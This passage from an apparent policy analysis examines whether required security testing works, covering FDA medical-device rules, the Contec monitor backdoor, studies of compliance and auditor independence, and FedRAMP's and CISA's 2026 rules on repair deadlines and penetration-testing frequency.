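FDA does not appear to publish a count of submissions that it refused or delayed over cybersecurity. Its *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year reports how quickly the agency reviews each type of submission. For submissions received in fiscal 2024, FDA met 14 of the 15 review goals whose outcome was known and missed the goal for total time to a decision on 510(k) submissions. That total covers every question a reviewer might raise, so it doesn't show how much time security questions added.

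The best available figures come from Blue Goat Cyber, a company that helps manufacturers with these submissions. *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*, by the company's founder, Christian Espinosa, analyses more than 30 letters in which FDA asked for additional information. The company had worked on all of them, so the sample leans towards manufacturers that wanted help with security. It also can't show what share of all submissions receive such letters.

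The letters do show what reviewers look for. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *Press kit*, 90% of them cited gaps in the software bill of materials. The list was rarely missing. More often, it lacked end-of-support dates for components or wasn't machine-readable. In one letter, the FDA complained nine times that the manufacturer had provided only a high-level description.

This is good evidence that reviewers read the documents, whereas some federal agencies could not show that they had read the ones for their cloud services. It's less clear that the corrections make devices safer, because a manufacturer could fix every gap in the list without making a pump any harder to break into. A missing support date can still matter a great deal, since that date determines how long the pump's software will receive patches. A file in the wrong format is a smaller problem, though it slows checks for newly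 discovered flaws.

FDA could produce much better figures without collecting anything new. It already audits a sample of the letters that list deficiencies in manufacturers' submissions. The fiscal 2024 audit found that 87% of the stated deficiencies came with an explanation of their basis. The auditors could also record how many deficiencies concerned security and how many of those concerned attack tests.

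### After the sale

A pump may stay in a hospital for many years, but a test before sale covers only the design and attack methods of that time. Suppose FDA clears the pump in 2026 and researchers find a flaw in its Wi-Fi software in 2029. The manufacturer can check its component list, confirm that the pump uses the flawed version and prepare a patch, all without attack-testing the pump. This is probably the cheapest way to deal with flaws that are already public.

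The list won't reveal a mistake in the manufacturer's own code, or two minor flaws that together let an intruder change a dose, so someone has to look for them. FDA recommends testing at regular intervals that suit the risk, such as every year, and wants the manufacturer's plan to include periodic security testing. Section 524B requires only a plan to "monitor, identify, and address" weaknesses, which a company could arguably satisfy by following public databases and answering researchers' emails. The statute doesn't specify whether a company that promised yearly tests in its plan must hold them.

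A change to the device can indirectly lead to a new attack test. If the company adds Bluetooth to the pump and the change needs FDA's review, section 524B applies to the new submission, and FDA recommends the full set of security documents. For a change of material or sterilisation method, the company can instead report whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities and how it has fixed earlier ones. This lighter reporting is a sensible way to save effort, but a pump that never changes may never be attack-tested again, even though attackers' methods will have improved.

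Manufacturers' duty to supply patches also doesn't ensure that devices are patched, because hospitals often have to install the patches and FDA generally doesn't regulate how hospitals maintain their equipment. GAO interviewed 19 organisations representing health systems, healthcare providers and patients, and 14 reported difficulties in getting federal help with device security. Eight of those 14 said they or their members could have trouble understanding the government's warnings about vulnerabilities. Some organisations said manufacturers might charge extra for protections such as encryption.

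If a manufacturer leaves a dangerous weakness unrepaired, FDA can treat the device as violating the law. Officials told GAO that they usually work with the manufacturer, including through voluntary recalls, and have sometimes sent warning letters. In September 2022, before section 524B, the government warned that someone could interfere with an insulin pump's wireless communication and make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. The manufacturer told users about the risk and how to respond.

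### The Illumina settlement

The Justice Department can also bring claims against companies over security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly billing the government on false pretences. The department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software and lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing the flaws, and that it falsely claimed to meet security standards. The settlement included no finding of liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), describes cases under this law as a new enforcement risk for device makers.

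The department based its claims on what Illumina had said about its products and did not rely on a breach. Under the card rules, by contrast, a company that tests badly may face no penalty until somebody breaks in. A manufacturer that exaggerates its testing to FDA and then sells to federal hospitals might risk claims like those against Illumina. The case wasn't a test of section 524B, because most of the sales took place before that section applied.

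The False Claims Act is a limited substitute for regular checks. It covers only claims on government money, and investigators usually need an insider to tell them what went wrong. A former Illumina manager brought this case and received a share of the settlement, as the law allows. An honest company with poor testers would have made no false statement, so it would face little risk under the law.

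### Older devices and the Contec monitors

Section 524B doesn't apply to a device that FDA authorised under an earlier submission unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs review. Hospitals can use an MRI scanner for decades, sometimes after its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. FDA keeps its general power to act against unsafe devices, including old ones. A hospital can move an old scanner to a separate part of its network or replace it, but neither measure gets the scanner tested.

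The CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, shows how long a flaw can last. It displays vital signs such as heart rate and came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, who writes about medical equipment. On 30 January 2025, FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned of three vulnerabilities in the monitor, one of which could let an outsider control it. Epsimed sold the same machine under its own name.

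The government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had analysed three versions of the monitor's built-in software. Its report, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, said that all three contained a hidden function with a fixed internet address and could leak patient data. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* gave the flaws a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. FDA now wants manufacturers to consider this kind of attack on many patients before sale.

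An anonymous outside researcher had reported the flaws, according to Security Affairs. *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*, published by The Record, reported that FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. A patch later became available.

Researchers quoted by SC Media disputed the word "backdoor" and thought the function was an insecure design. If they are right, a competent tester who watched the monitor's network traffic would have had a good chance of noticing it contact an unfamiliar address. If somebody at the manufacturer planted the function, a test that the manufacturer commissioned would have been a poor safeguard, because the company could have excluded it from the test. In either case, independent researchers need to be able to examine devices already on sale and have somewhere to report what they find. Section 524B supports reporting by requiring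 a disclosure procedure, but it doesn't provide anyone to examine the devices.

### Why disclosure counts can mislead

GAO's review appeared nine months after section 524B took effect, which was too early to tell whether the section had made devices safer. For the period before the law, the review cites a Federal Bureau of Investigation notice reporting that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022, and that the average medical device had 6.2 vulnerabilities. These figures suggest plenty of room for improvement, but they include only weaknesses that somebody had found.

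A later rise in disclosures would not show that the law had failed. Suppose a typical pump designed before the law has 20 flaws, and researchers find and disclose 10% of them, or two, in its first year on sale. If the law halves the flaws in a new model to ten, but component lists and disclosure procedures help researchers find 30% of them in the first year, disclosures rise to three. Recalls could rise in the same way if manufacturers who learn of more flaws recall more devices.

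Comparing old and new devices in a single year has the opposite problem. Researchers have had longer to study the old ones, so a pump that went on sale last year might have a clean record only because nobody has examined it closely. March 2023 is also an imprecise cutoff, since FDA had issued security guidance for networked devices as early as 2005 and delayed refusals until October 2023.

A fairer comparison would give the same testers the same number of days with pairs of similar devices, one in each pair authorised shortly before the law and the other after it. If the newer devices took longer to break into, that would be evidence of improvement, though it wouldn't show how much of it was due to penetration tests rather than the other requirements.

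Incident counts are an even weaker measure. Health officials reported in 2023 that flaws in medical devices did not appear to be among the most common ways attackers get into hospitals. Hospital breach figures, which the next section covers, could therefore stay the same even if every new device were much more secure.

FDA's guidance contains some better measures. The agency recommends that manufacturers track what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it then took to reach every device in use. It also recommends that they include the averages in new submissions and in the annual reports on devices with premarket approval. If these figures were pooled across manufacturers, they would show whether repairs are getting faster, which the card industry's statistics and the Bank of England's summaries do not show. The time until a patch reaches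 every device matters most to patients, but manufacturers may not know it when hospitals install the patches, and FDA asks for it only "to the extent known".

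## Research on whether required security work reduces harm

To learn whether mandatory attack tests reduce harm, researchers would need to compare organisations that had to run them with similar ones that didn't. The closest studies address related questions: whether hospitals benefit less from security they were pressured to buy, whether a company can follow a standard exactly and still be vulnerable, whether system owners fix the flaws testers find, and whether auditors report more honestly when the firm they audit doesn't choose them. The findings are good reasons to require repairs and to care who chooses the tester, but they don't show whether attack tests prevent breaches.

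### Voluntary and required security in hospitals

US healthcare is convenient for studying required security because the law makes organisations disclose breaches and detailed data exist on the security technology they buy. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared investments made before a breach with those made in response to one, and examined whether outside pressure changed the results. Their sample was 2,386 healthcare organisations with data from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a breach at any given time.

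Kwon and Johnson found that organisations that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates and got more for their money than those that waited. But outside pressure weakened the benefit, and they concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned organisations to invest voluntarily or under pressure. A hospital that buys encryption unprompted probably has managers who also train staff and replace old computers, so some of the apparent benefit of voluntary spending may come from better management. A regulator also needs to know something different, which is whether a hospital that buys security because of a rule is safer than it would have been without the rule. Required spending could reduce harm less than voluntary spending does and still be much better than no spending.

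Kwon and Johnson later studied hospitals that had formally attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). They found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders, though attesting to the standards of a record system was unlikely to stop a dishonest employee.

### Security for show

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* that some hospitals buy security technology symbolically, as a householder might put up an alarm sticker without installing an alarm. They combined data on up to 5,882 hospitals, about 80% of the US total, with records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted the security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers.

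They then used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that sorts hospitals into groups by how their breach risk changes over the years. They set the number of groups at two in advance, on theoretical grounds. The risk climbed steeply in one group, which they called symbolic adopters, and stayed fairly flat after 2006 in the other, which they called substantive adopters.

Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches, the opposite of what Angst and colleagues expected. Among symbolic adopters, the link between technology and breaches grew stronger over time. Among substantive adopters, it neither grew significantly nor reversed. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller and run for profit, and to belong to smaller hospital groups. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

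This is weaker evidence of symbolic compliance than the labels suggest. Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether staff used the technology properly. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the "symbolic" group's worse records are unsurprising. The hospitals' other characteristics fit the theory, but old, small hospitals might also have more breaches because they have less money.

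The number of symbolic adopters must also be small. The model's estimated risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive ones, yet only 121 hospitals had a recorded breach that year. If the model roughly matches that count, at most about 320 hospitals were symbolic adopters (121 ÷ 0.378), or 5% of the sample. So even if the study's estimates are right, they don't show that most hospitals buy security for show.

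The breach counts are also uncertain. When a hospital group had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the group. This is partly why they found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. Their technology count also included intrusion detection systems, which can reveal breaches that a hospital without them would miss. Neither team's technology count included attack tests.

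### Flaws in the standards themselves

A company can also follow a rule sincerely and remain exposed because the rule is badly written. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases in three US standards, for federal tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid. They read each standard line by line, assumed that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more, and recorded what could still go wrong. They kept only the problems they all agreed on.

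The researchers found 148 problems, 46 of them in version 3.2 of PCI DSS. They rated eight of the 46 as high risk, including one about penetration tests. The standard required companies to correct the weaknesses that testers found but did not set a deadline or specify who was responsible. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Version 4.0.1 still sets no deadline for these repairs.

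A few rules could make security worse. The tax standard required staff to change passwords regularly, which encourages them to write new ones down near their desks. Two clauses in PCI DSS added checks only for companies that had installed certain optional protections, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing them. The researchers considered this a low risk, but a rule for AI agents could easily repeat the mistake, for example by requiring extra tests only from companies that monitor their agents.

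Stevens and colleagues checked their judgements by showing 49 of the problems to four compliance experts. The experts had already seen 36 of them in practice, thought ten were plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors treat a standard as a literal checklist, which supports the researchers' assumption about how organisations read standards.

The expert on the electricity rules, who had helped write many of them, also thought the fines discouraged companies from taking extra precautions that might uncover more weaknesses. Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day, even for violations they had reported themselves. This is one person's opinion, but it is an informed one, and it supports punishing companies for failing to repair a weakness rather than for finding it.

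The study's main limitation is that it identifies what could go wrong but not how often it does. Only one expert reviewed the PCI DSS problems, and the researchers deliberately gave the experts the most serious ones. Many organisations also do more than a standard requires, so a flaw in its text matters most at companies that do the minimum. A follow-up paper, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examines the extra measures that organisations add to fill gaps in compliance programmes.

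### What the Pentagon did with its findings

The best-known evidence on repairs comes from the US military. In 2018, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found that nearly all the major programmes they tested had weaknesses that could disrupt a mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

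Some of these weaknesses were already known. According to one test report, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

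The 1-in-20 figure comes from a single report that GAO presented as an example. GAO did not calculate an overall repair rate for Pentagon programmes. Weapons are also harder to repair than websites. Officials on one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but said that fully testing a patch could take months because a faulty one might endanger an aircraft. In the 1-in-20 case, however, officials did not blame the difficulty of the repair. They apparently thought they had dealt with the problem until a second attack showed they had not, which is a strong argument for compulsory retests.

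Later Pentagon documents give limited information about repairs. Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reported that red teams were finding military networks harder to break into. The Pentagon's testing office, known as DOT&E, called the improvements encouraging but estimated that they were not outpacing adversaries' growing capabilities. This is some evidence that defences improved during years of regular attack tests, though the military was also increasing its other security efforts.

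In the 2023 fiscal year, DOT&E reported that its teams had told system owners and network defenders about all the vulnerabilities they found, so that the owners could fix them. But owners also knew about the 20 vulnerabilities in GAO's example, so telling owners about a vulnerability doesn't guarantee that they will fix it. In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E argues for finding weaknesses early in development, when they are much cheaper to fix.

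Follow-up was still a concern in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025), which examined how the military had dealt with known flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. The audit recommended a new process for following through on actions agreed in repair plans. It also recommended that units keep their lists of hardware and software up to date, because a unit can't repair a device it doesn't know it has. These flaws were not found through an attack test, but a repair plan can fail in the same way however a flaw is found.

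### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and the plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

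The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for the new system. At these plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

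Because chance decided which plants got the new system, cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors can't explain the difference. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common pool or repeating measurements. A regulator that copied only the payment system might get a much smaller effect.

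The experiment is relevant to attack tests because merchants, cloud companies and banks generally hire and pay their own testers, as the Gujarat plants did with their auditors. It also lends credibility to the doubts that assessors reportedly expressed in private about GCC High.

A clean penetration test report is harder to disprove, though, than a smoke measurement, which a second team can repeat. To check testers as the researchers checked auditors, a regulator would have to send a second tester to some of the same systems or plant flaws for testers to find, as Rahaman and colleagues did with scanners.

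A company also has more to gain from an honest attack test than a factory has from an honest pollution reading, because the company suffers at least some of the damage from a break-in, while the factory's neighbours breathe most of its smoke. Companies that worry about criminals may therefore want a demanding tester even when they are paying for the test. The conflict of interest is likely to be worst where a company mainly wants a certificate and its customers would bear most of the harm. This could often be true of AI agents, since a hijacked agent might send out customers' messages or spend their money.

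Assigning testers at random has drawbacks. Someone who knows online shops may not be much use in testing a bank's payment network, and a company might reasonably hesitate to give a stranger access to its live systems. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing at random from testers qualified for that kind of system. In Gujarat, the drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that received the honest reports and could punish the worst offenders. Honest penetration tests would probably have less effect under the card rules, because small merchants' reports may never leave the company.

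### Which controls go with fewer incidents

Insurers know which of their customers suffered costly incidents, so they can compare customers with different defences. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they included, though Woods also holds a university post. A 2021 academic review had concluded that the evidence could not yet show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour were able to conclude more by adding the industry reports and looking for results that several studies shared.

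Reducing the attack surface and installing security patches quickly consistently ranked highest among the measures. Reducing the attack surface means closing unused connections, removing unnecessary software and tightening settings. In Coalition's data, customers with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

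The insurance broker Marsh compared companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. A higher number in this table means a larger reduction in claims among companies that used the control.

| Control | Reduction factor in Marsh's data |
|---|---|
| Tightening system settings ("hardening") | 5.58 |
| Restricting powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
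| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| A second login check | 1.44 |

A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, did worst of the 11 controls Marsh tested. Yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that this check cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may introduce the check inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk much.

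None of the results Woods and Seymour report isolates the effect of penetration testing. The closest is an IBM finding that companies with a tested plan for responding to incidents had lower breach costs, but rehearsing a response doesn't require anyone to attack the company. Woods and Seymour warn against reading much into this kind of missing evidence, because researchers tend to study whatever they can measure from outside. For example, an insurer can scan a customer's website for old software, but it can't see whether the customer hired a good penetration tester.

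Asking customers whether they run penetration tests would not be enough to show that the tests work, because careful companies are more likely to run them. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, while the rest are careless and have a 4% chance. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones run tests, and the tests do nothing, 1.6% of tested companies will have a breach each year, compared with 3.4% of untested ones. The tests would seem to cut breaches by more than half. They would score about 2.1 on Marsh's scale, ahead of training, email filtering and the second login check.

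None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so this problem affects the whole ranking to some extent. It is less worrying for patching, because several studies had consistent results and it is clear why removing a known flaw would help.

### What this research can say about attack tests

An attack test reduces harm if it leads the owner to remove a weakness that a criminal would otherwise have used. Pentagon and bank testers regularly find serious weaknesses, and the insurance data suggest that fixing weaknesses such as missing patches and careless settings makes claims less likely. But the evidence on whether owners make the repairs is mixed: about 85% of the companies in Verizon's 2023 sample could show that they had corrected and retested their findings, while one weapons programme had fixed 1 in 20.

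Even a completed repair may not prevent a breach. Suppose an intruder could reach the ceramics shop's orders by four routes, the tester finds two, and the contractor repairs one. The test has worked as intended, but three routes remain and the intruder needs only one. The benefit depends on two things that none of these studies measured: whether the repaired route was the easiest to find, and whether the contractor looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

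A randomised trial could answer the question more directly, without waiting for breaches. A regulator introducing a new testing duty could draw lots to decide which 100 of 200 similar companies must hold a test in the first year. After that year, independent testers who didn't know which companies were in which group would attack all 200. If they reached their target at 80 of the companies without the duty and 60 of those with it, the gap of 20 percentage points would be about three times its standard error of 6.3 points, and so unlikely to be due to chance. Hired testers are an imperfect substitute for criminals, but random selection would separate the effect of the duty from the habits of companies that choose to test.

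## US government cloud moves from fixed dates to continuous testing, 2025 to 2026

FedRAMP is replacing monthly scans and much of its paperwork with automated checks that cloud companies run every few days. It is also loosening the requirement for a yearly penetration test. Under FedRAMP's older type of approval, the test is still a separate requirement, but the company now decides how often to run it. Under the newer type, the test is one of several accepted ways to look for weaknesses. Frequent automated checks should find many flaws sooner, but not the kinds they can't detect.

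### From documents to live evidence

FedRAMP launched the new approach, 20x, in March 2025. According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, the aim is to replace reviews of long documents with measurable evidence that agencies can reuse. In late June 2026 FedRAMP finalised its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both 20x and the older type of approval, Rev5. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

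Approved services now have a "certification" in one of four classes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) that Classes B, C and D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels. Class A is for companies that plan to earn a higher class later. The campsite booking service would be in Class C.

Under 20x, a company has to show that it meets a list of short statements about good practice. Two examples from FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) are that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs, and that the company keeps reviewing its logs. The booking company must check its computers and software against its stated practices at least every three days, and a Class B company must do so at least every seven days. Anything a machine can't check needs a review every three months. Rev5 services in Classes C and D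 need the automated check only once a month.

During the pilot, FedRAMP called this persistent validation. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains the term using a firewall. Verification confirms that the company has set the firewall to block certain traffic, while validation confirms that the firewall actually blocks it. Validation is much better evidence, because a setting can be correct and still have no effect. Validation resembles a small attack test, but it covers only the protections the company has described.

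The results go into structured files that an agency's software can read. Every quarter the company sends agencies a report on incidents, major changes and any weaknesses it has decided to accept. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies must give notice 30 business days before a "transformative" change, but can report an "adaptive" one up to ten business days after finishing it. The 2025 playbook required the agency's approval for both.

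### The directive that moved the deadline

FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on finding and fixing weaknesses compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 10 June 2026, however, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets how quickly civilian federal agencies must repair flaws. The directive does not bind contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but it tells agencies to review their contracts.

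Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) announced that the monthly scans most approved services relied on were "insufficient" for agencies to meet the directive. It brought the compulsory date forward to 7 December 2026. A company that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification after that. This is a much firmer threat than the optional triggers in the 2025 playbook, but the GCC High case showed how hard it is to withdraw a product that many agencies already use.

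CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each repair deadline on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Does CISA's catalogue list the flaw as one that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

There are 16 possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists them all in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. This table condenses them.

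| Affected system and attack | Not known to be exploited: partial control | Not known to be exploited: total control | Already exploited: partial control | Already exploited: total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
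| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

*The agency must also look for signs that an intruder has already got in.

The directive relaxes some deadlines and tightens others. An agency can leave a flaw until the next major upgrade if the system isn't exposed, nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, and an attack can't be automated. This seems reasonable, since an agency that treats every flaw as urgent will have less time for the dangerous ones.

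CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a number in the public CVE list. That helps with flaws in widely used software, but a penetration tester may find an unnumbered mistake in the booking company's own code. FedRAMP's rules cover both kinds of weakness, and it acknowledges that its earlier guidance on scanning mostly dealt with numbered flaws and left others unaddressed.

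### How FedRAMP ranks weaknesses

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets repair times using similar factors. The cloud provider first judges whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the weakness. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, explains in *FedRAMP 2026 Vulnerability Rules Make Reachability a Requirement* that exploitation must be realistic in normal operation, not just possible in theory. The provider then judges whether the weakness is reachable from the internet and rates the potential harm to agencies on a scale that goes up to 5.

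These are the times for a Class C service such as the booking system.

| Potential harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The limit for the most dangerous weaknesses is 12 hours in Class D and four days in Class B. The 2018 rules allowed 30 to 180 days, so the new limits are far shorter for urgent weaknesses and slightly longer for the least important ones.

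A company can meet the target by reducing a flaw's potential harm enough to lower its rating. For example, if a flaw in the booking service lets one customer read another's reservations, the company could switch off the affected page today and rewrite the code next week. Accepting temporary fixes protects agencies sooner than a rule that counted only finished repairs, but it also makes it easier for companies to leave those fixes in place.

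Companies must look for weaknesses promptly, track them and respond to them, but the repair times in the table are recommendations, which companies "should" meet. FedRAMP expects companies to meet CISA's deadlines for flaws in CISA's catalogue unless they have a valid technical reason not to.

The company also rates its own findings, as merchants do under the card rules. FedRAMP places one useful limit on this freedom by requiring the company to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which would benefit from a slower deadline.

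### What happened to the yearly penetration test

The new detection rule requires companies to find weaknesses using "appropriate techniques such as" assessments, scans, bug bounties and penetration tests. Because penetration tests are only an example, this rule alone does not require one. Whether a company has a separate duty to run one depends on the type of certification.

| Certification | Penetration test | Red team exercise |
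|---|---|---|
| Rev5, Class B | Required, at an interval the company chooses | Not required |
| Rev5, Classes C and D | Required, with independent testers, at an interval the company chooses | Required, in a form the company chooses |
| 20x, Classes B, C and D | One accepted method among several | No separate duty |

For Rev5 services, FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* keeps NIST's control CA-8 but lets the company choose which systems to test and how often. An assessor must review the control every year for Class B services. For Classes C and D, the yearly review covers the use of independent testers and the red team exercises. A company could still choose to test only every two years, and the assessor could confirm that it had followed its own rule.

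The guidance for CA-8, once much more detailed, is now a single sentence that makes penetration testing part of vulnerability detection and subject to the same rules. It omits the six attack routes that testers previously had to try. The detection rules also include an instruction to companies not to weaken their security to make testing easier, which reverses the 2022 guidance on switching off defences. This may make tests more realistic but cause them to miss flaws that a firewall happens to hide.

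The indicators for 20x services cover areas such as accounts, logging, configuration and recovery, but don't add a penetration test. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked NIST's controls on penetration tests, independent testers and red team exercises to the general detection rule. A 20x company could therefore argue that scans, automated checks and a bug bounty were enough, and its assessor would have to decide whether those techniques were "appropriate". Many companies will presumably keep hiring testers, because commercial customers ask for reports and PCI DSS requires companies that handle card data to have a test.

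Elevate, a consultancy that sells these tests, calls penetration testing a required technique in *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* and advises companies to test at least once a year. This is sensible, especially combined with its suggestion to test after major changes, but it is stricter than the official texts, which do not set a yearly minimum.

FedRAMP removed most of its fixed values because it found that a minimum tends to become a ceiling (*Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)*, 2026). If a rule requires a task every 30 days, companies promise to do it every 30 days, even when they already do it daily for their commercial customers. FedRAMP instead expects companies to record what they actually do, and agencies can read those records.

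This argument is convincing for automated tasks, which cost almost nothing to repeat, but weaker for attack tests, because few companies would hire testers every month even if the rule allowed it. Removing the minimum frequency for an expensive task is more likely to make companies do it less often. The effect will grow as 20x replaces Rev5, since FedRAMP expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by about 2029.

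### Why a year became too long

CISA cites AI as one reason for its directive. It warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on systems that haven't installed it. A patch shows attackers which part of the software was faulty, and AI can help them work out how to exploit the old version. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA also cited AI's effect on the number of flaws being discovered.

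AI also affects deadlines because they depend partly on whether an attack can be automated. Suppose an exposed system has a flaw that gives an attacker total control, but only a skilled person can exploit it. The agency has 14 days to fix it. If an AI system becomes able to carry out every step reliably, the deadline for the same flaw falls to three days.

Faster repairs help most with flaws that are already public. They don't help with flaws the company hasn't found, because FedRAMP starts counting repair time only when the company evaluates a flaw. How long those flaws go undiscovered depends on how often the company tests and how good each test is.

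Let *T* be the number of months between tests and *d* the probability that one test finds a given flaw. If the flaw appears at a random time, the next test is on average *T*/2 months away. Each test that misses it adds another *T* months, and the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The mean wait is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

A yearly test that finds the flaw half the time takes an average of 12 × (2 − 0.5) = 18 months to find it. A monthly test that finds it one time in five takes an average of 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5 months. The weaker test finds the flaw sooner because the company runs it more often. Even a yearly test that never missed the flaw would take an average of six months, which a monthly test could match by finding the flaw about 15% of the time.

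Cheaper tests matter because a company can run them more often. If a yearly test by people costs $36,000 and an AI tool can run a weaker one for $3,000, the company can run 12 automated tests a year for the same money. In the example above, this switch cuts the mean wait by 13.5 months, while shortening the repair time from 30 days to two saves only four weeks.

Faster attackers make the wait more dangerous. Suppose attackers have the same chance of finding the flaw each month and take 24 months on average. They would find it before the yearly tester 44% of the time and before the monthly tester 16% of the time. If AI cut the attackers' average to six months, those figures would rise to 77% and 43%. The company would then need monthly tests to be about as safe as it used to be with yearly ones.

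### Why repeating a test may not help

The formula assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding the flaw, but a tool that runs the same checks every month will keep missing any kind of mistake those checks can't detect.

In the worst case, the monthly tool finds the same 20% of flaws every time, so 80% remain after a year. If the 12 tests were independent, only 7% would remain (0.8^12). A single yearly test that finds half the flaws would leave 50%. The monthly tool therefore beats the yearly test only if its later runs find enough of the flaws that the first run missed.

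Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and the tool finds each one 39% of the time, while the other half are hard and it finds each one 1% of the time. The average detection rate is still 20%, but the mean wait rises from 4.5 months to about 51, almost entirely because of the hard flaws. A flaw in how the booking service handles refunds might be a hard one, because detecting it requires an understanding of what refunds are for.

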